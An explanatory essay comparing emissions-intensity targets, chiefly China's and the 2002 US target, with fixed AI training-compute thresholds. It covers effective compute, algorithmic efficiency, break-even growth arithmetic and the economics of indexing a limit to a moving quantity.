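# Emissions-intensity targets, fixed AI compute thresholds, and proposals to index them

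## What an intensity target and a compute threshold each hold fixed

An emissions-intensity target commits an economy to emit less carbon dioxide per unit of output. A compute threshold in AI regulation is an amount of arithmetic, and a developer who uses more than that amount to train a model takes on legal duties. Governments have argued over intensity targets since the 1990s. Compute thresholds are newer, and the first to take effect came in a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, but total emissions also depend on output, which has kept growing. Similarly, a compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, but a model's capabilities also depend on training methods, which have kept improving. Some researchers have proposed indexing the compute threshold so that it moves with measured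 progress in training methods, much as pensions move with inflation.

### Ratios and totals in climate policy

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Divide a country's carbon dioxide emissions by its GDP and the result is its carbon intensity. Herzog, Baumert and Pershing (2006), in *Target*, a study for the World Resources Institute, put the United States at 579 tons of carbon dioxide per million dollars of GDP in 2002 and France at 244. Two things drive the ratio: how much energy the economy uses per dollar, and how much carbon that energy carries. France's figure is low in large part because of its nuclear plants. (The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, uses "carbon intensity" more narrowly, for carbon dioxide per unit of energy.)

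An intensity target commits a country to lower its carbon intensity by a stated percentage, with no limit on total emissions. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, China offered to cut its carbon intensity by 40–45 percent from the 2005 level by 2020, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. An absolute cap limits total emissions, however much the economy grows or shrinks. Industrialized countries accepted caps under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

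Herzog and colleagues compare carbon intensity to the fuel a car burns per mile. A driver who switches to a car that burns a third less fuel per mile, then drives twice as far, burns a third more fuel. Unlike a limit on gallons per mile, a limit on total gallons restricts how far people drive.

### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts by running data through the model. This work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the speed at which they are performed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate,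 a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would keep about a thousand such chips busy for a year.

Regulators care about capability, meaning the tasks a model can do, not arithmetic for its own sake. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, distinguishes capability from performance, a technical measure such as loss (the amount of error in a model's predictions). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

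The car analogy applies here too, with gallons standing for training compute and miles per gallon for algorithmic efficiency. Suppose drivers must register any trip that takes more than 100 gallons. At 30 miles per gallon, the rule covers trips longer than 3,000 miles. If cars improve to 60 miles per gallon, a 3,000-mile trip takes only 50 gallons and no longer has to be registered.

### The factor that each rule leaves free

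Total emissions are a product of two terms:

emissions = carbon intensity × GDP

An intensity target sets a schedule for reducing carbon intensity but does not limit GDP. If GDP grows faster than intensity falls, emissions rise even if the country meets its target. By Herzog and colleagues' figures, carbon intensity in the United States fell 17 percent between 1990 and 2002 while emissions rose 18 percent, which implies that GDP grew by about 42 percent.

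World emissions also rose while carbon intensity fell. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) splits emissions further, into population, GDP per person, energy per unit of GDP and carbon dioxide per unit of energy, a breakdown known as the Kaya identity. From 1970 to 2004, population grew by an average of 1.6 percent a year and GDP per person by 1.8 percent, so output grew by roughly 3.4 percent a year. Energy per unit of GDP fell 1.2 percent a year and carbon dioxide per unit of energy fell 0.2 percent, so carbon intensity fell by about 1.4 percent a year, less than half the rate at which output grew. Emissions rose 1.9 percent a year.

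For AI the corresponding product is

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to match a model's performance using the methods of some base year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) includes an early calculation of it for 2012 to 2018. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

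A compute threshold fixes an amount of training compute and lets algorithmic efficiency vary. Suppose efficiency doubles every year, as in an illustration from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), and a legislature sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Three years later, efficiency is eight times higher, so a model trained just under the threshold has the effective compute of a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the year of the law. A developer could match the models that worried the legislature with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, without triggering any obligations. The real rate is disputed, but it is not small. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

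The two failures are opposite in form, though they have looked alike so far. An intensity target is a ratio, while the harm comes from total emissions. A compute threshold is already a total, but the amount of capability that each unit of compute yields keeps changing. The lesson from climate policy that regulators should limit totals and distrust ratios therefore doesn't help with AI. Climate regulators at least know which quantity to cap, and the argument is over who will accept the cap and at what cost. AI regulators can easily cap compute, but it is the wrong quantity to cap.

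An intensity target limits emissions, though loosely, whereas the compute thresholds in laws so far let developers cross them whenever they like, provided they then report, test and take precautions. If GDP grows faster than the target lowers intensity, carbon dioxide emissions rise. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so some models the regulator meant to examine fall below the threshold. Whether anyone is harmed as a result depends on what those models can do and who uses them.

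### An identity and an approximation

Carbon intensity is emissions divided by GDP, so multiplying it by GDP gives emissions for any country in any year. Economists call this an accounting identity. It holds even when the GDP figure is wrong, because if a statistics office overstates output, the intensity comes out too low in exact proportion and the product does not change. The error does make the country's progress toward its intensity target look better than it is, which is a reason to worry about the target. Emissions from different places can be added together because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries. A ton from a Polish power station warms the planet as much as a ton from a truck in California.

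National statisticians publish GDP, but the compute equation depends on algorithmic efficiency, which nobody observes directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, researchers usually infer it by subtracting the part of capability growth that extra compute accounts for and attributing the remainder to algorithmic progress. Economists estimate productivity growth in the same way. The remainder also includes gains from anything else that improved over the same period, such as better training data.

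It is also unclear whether the two terms simply multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM, which was standard until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly lax level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. When they extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2017, the gap was about 77 times. The efficiency gain from the same change of design therefore depends on how much compute the developer has.

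Cunningham and colleagues accept this finding and call the simple product "misspecified". To show how much the choice of formula could matter, they give a deliberately extreme alternative, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and efficiency. With compute of 2 and efficiency of 10, in arbitrary units, the simple product gives a capability of 20 and the alternative gives 4. If efficiency rises to 100, the simple product gives 200, but the alternative stays at 4 because the run is too small to use the better method, and only more compute would raise capability.

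If the simple product were right, every advance in method would loosen a fixed threshold, for large and small developers alike. If the extreme alternative were right, a run of a given size would stop gaining capability once new methods helped only larger runs, and a fixed threshold would keep marking the same capability. Gundlach and colleagues' results fall in between. Most of the individual improvements they tested helped by about the same factor at every scale they tried, though the combined gain was under tenfold. The product is still a usable approximation, but it probably overstates how fast a small developer can catch up.

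Effective compute is also an imperfect proxy for harm. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. For example, capability doesn't always improve steadily as loss falls. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Work after the main training run can also change capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve capability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while using very little extra compute.

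The last link, from capability to risk, depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how good the defenses are. Some dangerous models also need little compute. When researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A ton of carbon dioxide does damage wherever it comes from, whereas a FLOP does none by itself, and training with 10²⁵ FLOPs can produce a model that is good for almost nothing.

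### Why regulators chose compute all the same

The case for regulating by compute rests mostly on how it compares with the alternatives. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and share them unseen. Chips, however, are physical objects, a few firms dominate the key steps in making them, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of power.

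The arithmetic is also easy to count. A developer can work it out from the design of the model and the quantity of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Outsiders can check the answer without learning how the model works, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. But there is no agreed standard for what to include. The EU's Act counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent. That was a fair description of practice in 2024, but developers publish too little about the later stages of training to tell whether it still is.

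Timing may have mattered as much as ease of counting in the choice of compute thresholds. Companies allocate compute for a large training run long in advance, so, according to a recital to the EU's Act, they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the line. Capability can't be tested until the model exists, and by then the developer has spent the money and somebody may already have stolen the model. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, using a chip rental price they admit is optimistic, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

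Compute's other merits would matter little if it were unrelated to capability. The evidence that the two are related comes from scaling laws. When developers train models of the same general design with more compute, loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve, and capability tends to improve. Heim and Koessler call this relationship the most important of compute's merits and perhaps the most controversial, but they still describe compute as "only a very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take.

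Of these merits, algorithmic progress most directly weakens the correlation with capability. A FLOP is as easy to count in 2026 as it was in 2023, and developers still plan their runs in advance. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who uses less compute to avoid a threshold gets a worse model if the methods stay the same, and that better methods are ordinary progress rather than evasion. This is a good answer to the charge that compute thresholds are easy to cheat, but it is less helpful to a regulator who wants to know about every model above a certain level of capability, since a model that falls below the threshold through ordinary progress can be as capable as one deliberately kept below it.

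## How emissions rise while an intensity target is met

Whether a country's emissions rise or fall while it meets its intensity target depends on how fast its economy grows, and the growth rate above which they rise is easy to calculate.

### The break-even rate of growth

Suppose GDP grows by a fraction g over some period and carbon intensity falls by a fraction c. Then

emissions at the end ÷ emissions at the start = (1 + g) × (1 − c)

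Emissions rise when the right-hand side exceeds 1. They hold steady when 1 + g equals 1 ÷ (1 − c), so for a target spread over n years

break-even growth per year = (1 ÷ (1 − c))^(1/n) − 1

Over the whole period, the percentage by which an economy can grow without raising emissions is always somewhat larger than the percentage cut in intensity. An economy that lowers its intensity by 20 percent can grow by 25 percent before emissions rise, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

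China's fifteenth five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes a binding target to cut carbon intensity by 17 percent. If intensity falls by exactly that much, GDP can grow by 20.5 percent over the five years (1 ÷ 0.83 = 1.205), or about 3.8 percent a year, with no change in emissions. The government's growth target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5 percent, and if GDP grew that fast in all five years, emissions would rise even though the intensity target had been met.

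| GDP growth per year | GDP after five years | Emissions if intensity falls 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | +15.9 percent | −3.8 percent |
| 3.8 percent | +20.5 percent | no change |
| 4.5 percent | +24.6 percent | +3.4 percent |
| 5 percent | +27.6 percent | +5.9 percent |

In *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a commentary for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, Myllyvirta and Schäpe also estimate that emissions would rise by 3 to 6 percent. Climate Action Tracker's *China's 15th five year plan* gives a rise of roughly 3 percent for growth of 4.5 percent.

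For 2026 alone, the target is a 3.8 percent cut in emissions intensity, which matches the break-even growth rate above only by coincidence. If the target is met exactly, emissions stay flat at growth of 3.95 percent. They could rise by 0.5 percent with growth of 4.5 percent, and by 1 percent with growth of 5 percent.

The target allows these increases, but they may not happen. In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*, Teng Fei, deputy director of an energy institute at Tsinghua University, warns against simply multiplying the growth and intensity figures. He points out that 5 percent growth is near the top of what people expect, while 17 percent is more like the minimum cut in intensity. His warning seems right. The formula gives the most a country can emit at a given rate of growth while still meeting its target, so it is a poor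 forecast of what the country will emit.

### The American target of 2002

In February 2002 President George W. Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto Protocol the year before, set a target of cutting US greenhouse gas intensity by 18 percent in ten years. Meeting that target would hold emissions level if the economy grew by about 2 percent a year. The US economy had grown by about 3 percent a year between 1990 and 2002. At that pace, emissions would have been about 10 percent higher in 2012 even if the target had been met exactly.

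Most of the cut was also likely to happen without any new policy. The White House projected that intensity would fall by 14 percent over the decade on existing trends. Carbon intensity had fallen 17 percent in the twelve years to 2002, according to the World Resources Institute, a rate of just over 14 percent per decade. The policy was therefore supposed to add about four percentage points to the cut, which would have left emissions in 2012 about 5 percent lower than without it.

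In the end the United States beat the target and emissions fell, for reasons that had little to do with the target. The recession that began at the end of 2007 slowed growth, and power companies switched from coal to cheap natural gas.

Governments can also set undemanding caps. Russia's cap under the Kyoto Protocol was its 1990 level of emissions, and its emissions had already collapsed along with Soviet industry. But an undemanding cap is easier to spot than an undemanding intensity target, because anyone can compare it with current emissions. Few voters know how fast intensity was already falling, which they need to know to judge whether an 18 percent cut is ambitious.

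### China's targets from 2009 to 2025

*Will China fulfil its key climate pledge?*, by Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, describes carbon intensity as the centerpiece of China's climate commitments since the 2009 Copenhagen conference. The upper end of China's Copenhagen offer was a 45 percent cut in intensity between 2005 and 2020. That cut would have kept emissions level if the economy had grown 4.1 percent a year. China's economy grew about twice as fast, so emissions could rise even if the target was met.

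According to official figures, China cut its emissions intensity by about 48 percent between 2005 and 2020, more than it had promised. But GDP in 2020 was about 3.3 times its 2005 level, so emissions rose by roughly 70 percent (3.3 × 0.52 ≈ 1.7). Emissions from energy and industrial processes reached 11.2 billion tons in 2020.

From 2011 China's government also put carbon intensity targets into its five-year plans. The targets were cuts of 17 percent for 2011–15 and 18 percent for 2016–20, and the government reported beating both. In 2015 it pledged internationally to cut intensity by 60–65 percent from the 2005 level by 2030. According to Larsen, a researcher at the London School of Economics, President Xi Jinping raised this to "over 65%" in December 2020.

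The plan for 2021–25 set a further cut of 18 percent. Analysts expected at the time that China would manage 20 percent or more (Patel, 2026, *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' mean for climate change?*). The yearly reductions that the statistics office reported come to only 12.4 percent, while Dialogue Earth's tally of the yearly reports gives 13 percent.

Huang Runqiu, the environment minister, blamed the Covid-19 pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions. The makeup of growth also changed. Electricity use grew faster than GDP in each of the five years, and Teng says more than a tenth of the new demand came from sources planners had not foreseen, such as data centers and factories that make solar cells, batteries and electric cars.

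Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculate that China's emissions rose 13 percent between 2020 and 2025, based on its reported GDP growth and a 12.4 percent fall in intensity. Those figures imply that GDP grew by about 29 percent. With the same growth, emissions would still have risen by nearly 6 percent if China had exactly met its target of cutting intensity by 18 percent.

### Emissions level off while the target slips

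Most of the increase in emissions came in the first part of the period. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*, dates the start of the plateau to March 2024. He estimates that emissions fell by 0.3 percent in 2025, as a 7 percent drop from cement outweighed a 0.1 percent rise from fossil fuels. Intensity, measured on fossil fuels alone, fell by 4.7 percent that year, almost exactly the 4.76 percent cut needed to keep emissions flat when the economy grows by 5 percent.

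A five-year target covers the total change in intensity between the first year and the last, and progress up to 2023 had been so slow that two better years could not make up for it. So China was missing its intensity target just as its emissions stopped growing. Between 2005 and 2020, it had met its target while emissions rose sharply. A recession would make the recent pattern more extreme. If GDP shrank by 3 percent and intensity stayed the same, emissions would fall by 3 percent with no progress on the target.

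The plateau came mainly from the power sector. Chinese demand for electricity grew by 520 terawatt-hours in 2025, and solar, wind and nuclear plants supplied an extra 530. Myllyvirta says this is the first such plateau on record without a slowdown in the growth of energy demand. The main exception was the chemical industry, whose emissions rose 12 percent. Without that increase, China's total emissions would have fallen by about 2 percent.

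China's emissions rose early in 2026, then fell by 1 percent in the second quarter (Myllyvirta 2026, *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*). They fell by 3.1 percent in the third quarter, the steepest quarterly drop since the Covid lockdowns of 2022, which left them 0.5 percent lower for the year to date (Myllyvirta 2026, *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*). If emissions for the whole year are also 0.5 percent lower and GDP grows by 4.5 percent, intensity will have fallen by 4.8 percent, one percentage point more than the 2026 target.

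Some of this could last. Additional clean power in the third quarter was more than twice the growth in electricity demand, and electric cars made up a record 67 percent of car sales in September. Other causes could reverse. War in the Middle East has disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up prices, construction is shrinking, and the economy has slowed. Myllyvirta says the outlook depends partly on how the government responds to the slowdown. A stimulus that relied on steel and cement would raise both GDP and emissions, and the intensity target would allow much of the increase in emissions.

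### A new way of counting

The government said in its March 2026 plan that carbon intensity had fallen by 17.7 percent in 2021–25, just short of its 18 percent goal. Its own yearly figures had come to a fall of 12.4 percent, but it had since changed what it counts.

Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, reconstructs how the metric changed. The old measure included carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, whether a company burned them for energy or used them as raw material, for example to make plastics. It left out process emissions, the carbon dioxide released by industrial processes such as the chemical reaction that turns limestone into cement. The only official description of the new measure is a footnote in the annual statistical report, which refers to emissions from "energy activities and industrial production". Myllyvirta takes this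 to mean that the new measure includes process emissions and excludes fossil fuels used as raw material.

Both changes make the recent record look better. Cement output fell by 30 percent between 2020 and 2025 as the property market slumped, so including cement adds a shrinking source. The use of fossil fuels as raw material grew by about 13 percent a year, so excluding it removes a fast-growing one.

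Multiplying the new intensity figure by GDP growth gives a rise in emissions of 690 million tons between 2020 and 2025, while the old figure gives 1,430 million. The difference is about as much as Germany emits in a year. Myllyvirta tried to explain it using output data. He attributes about 300 million tons to the fall in cement output and about 100 million to carbon stored in products such as plastics and rubber, while emissions from burning plastic waste and smelting metal rose by about 60 million. His adjusted estimate of the rise is 1,070 million tons, which leaves some 380 million unexplained. He concludes that some emissions are either deliberately excluded from the new measure or missed because of poor monitoring, most likely in the chemical industry.

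Three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a Chinese think tank, answered this criticism in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They put the fall on the old measure at 13–15 percent, a little better than 12.4 percent but still well short of the target. Their main argument is that the new measure brings cement, steel and chemical processes under a binding target for the first time, and that cleaner electricity alone can't remove these emissions. They accept that the timing makes the 2021–25 result look better, but reply that the lower level now becomes the baseline, so any rebound in cement will count against later targets. They also say the change doesn't affect the 2030 pledge, because China will report on it to the United Nations using its full national emissions inventory.

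China has not yet published whether its new measure fully covers the chemical industry's emissions. Myllyvirta thinks it drops fossil fuels used as raw material, while the think tank's specialists write as if the industry's emissions are now fully included. If the specialists are right, the growing coal-to-chemicals industry, which turns coal into products such as plastics and fertilizer, faces a tighter rule than before, but if Myllyvirta is right, its emissions can keep climbing while China meets its targets. The difference matters because making olefins (a building block of plastics) from coal releases about ten times as much carbon dioxide as making them from oil. China's next report to the UN, due by the end of 2026, may settle the question.

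The new measure has made China's 2030 goal look easier to reach. According to Patel, China would have needed to cut emissions intensity by 23 percent in 2026–30 to reach 65 percent below the 2005 level on the old measure. With annual economic growth of 5 percent, emissions would have had to fall by about 2 percent over the period. A 17 percent cut reaches only about 62 percent below 2005 on the old figures but about 64.5 percent on the new ones, assuming that the change makes no difference to the years before 2020. Planners may have settled on 17 percent because it almost meets the pledge on the new measure.

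Measured intensity also changes when national statisticians revise GDP, which they do after economic censuses and when they update their estimates of inflation. If they raise GDP by the same proportion in every year, the percentage cut in intensity stays the same. But if they raise the 2025 figure by 2 percent and leave 2020 unchanged, a cut of 12.4 percent becomes 14.1 percent, even though emissions are the same.

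GDP revisions also make it risky to calculate emissions from intensity, according to the think tank's specialists. Myllyvirta combined the new intensity figure with the GDP growth that the statistics office had reported each year. If the office calculated intensity using a 2025 GDP figure about 3 percent higher, relative to 2020, than those growth rates imply, the unexplained 380 million tons would disappear. This is only a possibility, because the specialists don't estimate how large the revisions were. An emissions cap would have avoided this part of the dispute, since checking one doesn't require GDP, but people would have disagreed just as strongly about which emissions to count.

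### Dual control

In 2024 the Chinese government announced that it would switch in 2026 from controlling energy use to controlling carbon emissions, both in total and per unit of GDP. Officials call this "dual control". The switch would be a large step because China has never had a binding cap on its total emissions.

So far only the intensity half has a published national number. Myllyvirta and Schäpe point out that the government called 2026 the first year of the transition but set only an intensity target. The plan for peaking emissions that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2026 again has the 17 percent cut and a 25 percent share for non-fossil energy. Climate Cooperation China's *China sets out how it intends to peak carbon emissions before 2030* notes that both are relative targets. Neither a higher share of clean energy nor a lower intensity guarantees lower emissions.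 Myllyvirta estimates that fossil fuel use would grow by about 3 percent a year if energy demand kept growing at its 2025 rate and the non-fossil share only reached 25 percent.

Under rules from April 2026, which Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) summarizes, China's central government will now grade each province every year on its total carbon emissions as well as its cut in carbon intensity. The other three control indicators are coal use, oil use and the share of non-fossil energy. A province that misses any of the five is graded "unqualified", and the results count when the Party decides on officials' promotions. Each province must draw up its own targets for 2030 and for every year before it, subject to central approval.

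If every province has a limit on its total emissions, those limits could together act as a national cap in practice, whether or not Beijing publishes one. How tight the cap would be depends on what the provinces propose and what the central government accepts, and local officials who need to pass the evaluation have an incentive to ask for looser limits. The full rules, in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法》* (2026), also let the central government consider natural disasters and other emergencies when it grades a province.

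China's pledge for 2035 also concerns a total. Xi has promised to cut all greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10 percent below their peak, as Liu (2026), in *What is in China’s new five-year plan for climate change?*, reports. In Carbon Brief's *What does China’s new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action?*, Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls this "a big psychological jump", since earlier targets only restrained growth. But the pledge is relative to a peak that may still lie ahead, and the intensity target helps determine how high it can be. If emissions rose by 5.9 percent by 2030, as the 17 percent target allows at 5 percent growth, and peaked there, a cut of 7–10 percent would leave them only about 1.5 to 5 percent below the 2025 level. (This treats carbon dioxide as if it moved in step with the other gases.)

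### A carbon market without a cap

China's national carbon market also began as an intensity rule. In a carbon market, the government issues allowances, companies must hand in one for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and those that run short buy from those with extra. European regulators cap emissions by deciding in advance how many allowances will exist, whereas in China the number depends on companies' output.

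In a hypothetical example, the benchmark for a coal plant is 0.8 tons per megawatt-hour, so a plant that generates 1 million megawatt-hours gets 800,000 free allowances. If it emits 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour, it must buy another 100,000, which gives it a reason to become more efficient. But if it generates 1.5 million megawatt-hours, it gets 1.2 million free allowances. A plant that emits less than the benchmark even makes money on each additional megawatt-hour of coal power, because it can sell the allowances it doesn't need.

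Emissions under the market rose about 16 percent in three years, from 4.5 billion tons in 2021, when trading began, to 5.2 billion in 2024, according to environment ministry figures cited by S&P Global. The market has no cap on total emissions and was not designed to prevent such an increase.

China's government plans to stop automatically giving companies more allowances when they produce more. ICAP, an international forum for governments that run carbon markets, reports that absolute caps will apply to sectors with fairly stable emissions as early as 2027. Officials want a market built on absolute caps by 2030. The market now covers power, steel, cement and aluminum, or about 60 percent of China's emissions, according to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. That share will reach about 80 percent once petrochemicals and chemicals join, an environment vice-minister said in Xinhua's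 *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026).

The change has yet to reach the allowances. *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* (高, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch from September, reports that companies will get their 2026 allowances free and on the basis of intensity, as before. The ministry's goal for the market up to 2030 is also an intensity target, a cut of about 3 percent in emissions per unit of product. Caps would start in sectors whose emissions are stable, where they matter least. Chemicals, the one big industry whose emissions were still growing in 2025, is the most likely to wait.

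### The case for keeping a ratio

Larsen defends the lower target as foresight. Chinese planners worry about imports of oil and gas, and coal is their reserve. If imports fail, factories can make chemicals from coal instead of oil, households may go back to coal heating, and fertilizer makers, which rely on natural gas for a fifth of their output, can switch to coal too. A looser climate target leaves room for these switches. Larsen wrote after the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about half of China's oil imports, had effectively closed, and he takes the crisis as proof that the caution was justified.

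So far China has not needed much of that room. During the crisis drivers used less oil and more electricity, and coal use fell by 3 percent in the third quarter. The room could still be worth having, because a longer disruption could still push China back toward coal.

Larsen's argument is a reason to set a loose target, but not a reason to make the target a ratio. An import shock usually slows the economy. If growth is 3 percent a year, a 17 percent cut in intensity over five years requires emissions to fall by 3.8 percent, and burning more coal in place of oil and gas would make this harder. So an intensity target tightens just when Larsen wants slack. A cap set 5 percent above the 2025 level would provide that slack in a slump and less of it in a boom.

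Others see the target as a minimum. Li Shuo told Patel that China's clean-technology industry is increasingly the main driver of emissions cuts, ahead of administrative controls, and the plateau in emissions since 2024 fits that view. China exceeded the minimum in 2011–15 and 2016–20 but fell far short of it in 2021–25. Climate Action Tracker argues that a target that allows emissions to rise fails to turn the clean-energy boom into a commitment, and that good international practice is to move to absolute cuts.

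Teng's defence does apply to ratios in particular. He says China has no cap mainly because nobody can predict its growth. An extra percentage point of growth a year raises output by about 5 percent after five years, which corresponds to 600–700 million tons of carbon dioxide. If planners set a cap assuming 4 percent growth and the economy grew by 5 percent, companies would have to cut emissions by that much more than planned, or the government would have to give up either the growth or the cap. If planners assumed 5 percent and growth was 4 percent, the cap would have that much slack and might restrain nobody. Teng adds that rich countries usually grow by 2–3 percent a year with smaller swings, so they can set a cap with more confidence.

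## When a limit tied to a moving index beats a fixed one

Economists have long debated Teng's point that a country can't sensibly cap its emissions without knowing how fast it will grow. An intensity target is in effect a cap indexed to GDP. If planners could forecast GDP perfectly, the index would make no difference, because they could announce either the emissions they wanted or that amount divided by expected GDP and get the same limit. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, start from this equivalence and ask what changes when the forecast is wrong.

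One study used an economic model built at MIT to simulate Germany's Kyoto Protocol commitment for 2010. Germany has a fixed cap in one version and, in the other, an intensity limit that allows the same emissions if the economy grows as expected, by 2.4 percent a year from 1995. The simulations then make growth faster or slower than that.

| Growth per year | Carbon price, fixed cap | Carbon price, intensity limit | Emissions, fixed cap | Emissions, intensity limit |
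|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent | $324 | $173 | 215 | 255 |
| 2.4 percent | $148 | $148 | 215 | 215 |
| 0.7 percent | $0 | $122 | 215 | 171 |

(Emissions are in millions of tons of carbon. The carbon price is the cost of cutting the last ton needed to comply, in 1995 dollars.)

The fixed cap holds emissions steady, but the price ranges from zero to more than twice what Germany expected. With the intensity limit, the price stays within about a fifth of its expected level, and emissions vary by about a fifth. The fixed cap reduces Germany's welfare by 2.5 percent in the boom and not at all in the slump, while the intensity limit reduces it by 1.2 percent in the boom and 0.9 percent in the slump.

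For carbon dioxide, many economists would rather stabilize the cost of cutting emissions than the quantity emitted. Warming depends on the gas that has built up over decades, so one country's overshoot in one period does little extra damage, while an unexpectedly high cost may lead a government to leave the agreement. Jotzo and Pezzey (2005) add in *Optimal intensity targets for emissions trading under uncertainty* that one country's boom often coincides with another's slump, which cancels part of the overshoot. The same reasoning favors a carbon tax even more strongly, because a tax fixes the price. Marschinski and Edenhofer (2010) report in *Revisiting the Case for Intensity Targets* that Newell and Pizer's 2008 paper on indexed regulation ranked an indexed limit second-best for about half the countries it covered.

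### How closely emissions must follow GDP

Indexing steadied the price in the German simulation because emissions there closely track GDP. When the link is loose, indexing can make the cost less predictable. Marschinski and Edenhofer work out how strong the link has to be for indexing to help, using the size of the cut a country ends up having to make as a proxy for cost.

Let e be the percentage by which a country's emissions, without any climate policy, turn out higher than forecast, and let y be the same for GDP. Suppose the government sets its limit at the level of emissions it forecasts. Under a fixed cap it must then cut e percent. Under a limit indexed to GDP, the allowance has also grown by y percent, so it must cut only e − y. The variance of a difference is

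variance of (e − y) = σe² + σy² − 2ρσeσy

where σe and σy are the standard deviations of the two forecast errors (roughly, the size of a typical miss) and ρ is the correlation between them. Under the fixed cap the variance is just σe². Indexing makes the required cut more predictable only if σy² is smaller than 2ρσeσy, which means

ρ > σy ÷ (2σe)

An emissions limit indexed to GDP beats a fixed one only if the correlation between GDP and emissions exceeds half the ratio of GDP's variability to that of emissions. Indexing adds the errors in GDP to the limit, and it removes errors in emissions only to the extent that the two move together. Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song established this condition formally, in a paper that Marschinski and Edenhofer build on.

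If emissions typically differ from their forecast by 4 percent and GDP by 3 percent, an intensity target gives a more predictable burden than a fixed cap only when the correlation between the two forecast errors exceeds 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375.

A limit can also be partly indexed. Ellerman and Sue Wing propose a weighted average of a fixed cap and an intensity limit, so that the allowance adjusts for only part of any surprise in GDP. If the allowance moves by k percent for each 1 percent surprise in GDP, the variance is smallest when k = ρσe ÷ σy. The table applies this formula to the same example.

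| Correlation | Typical miss, fixed cap | Typical miss, full indexing | Typical miss, best degree of indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 percent | 5.0 percent | 4.0 percent (k = 0) |
| 0.375 | 4.0 percent | 4.0 percent | 3.7 percent (k = 0.5) |
| 0.6 | 4.0 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.2 percent (k = 0.8) |
| 0.75 | 4.0 percent | 2.6 percent | 2.6 percent (k = 1) |

Indexing an emissions limit to GDP brings modest gains unless the two are highly correlated. Marschinski and Edenhofer calculate that it can reduce uncertainty by at most 13, 20 and 34 percent at correlations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. If there is no correlation and errors in GDP are as large as those in emissions, full indexing doubles the variance.

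A stricter target lowers the minimum correlation somewhat. If the government sets its limit 20 percent below forecast emissions, a 1 percent rise in GDP raises the limit by only 0.8 percent of forecast emissions, and the minimum in the example falls from 0.375 to 0.3. This assumes that cost depends on the number of tons cut. Marschinski and Edenhofer point out that the cost of some measures, such as switching from coal to gas or nuclear power, may depend more on the percentage cut, in which case the minimum returns to 0.375.

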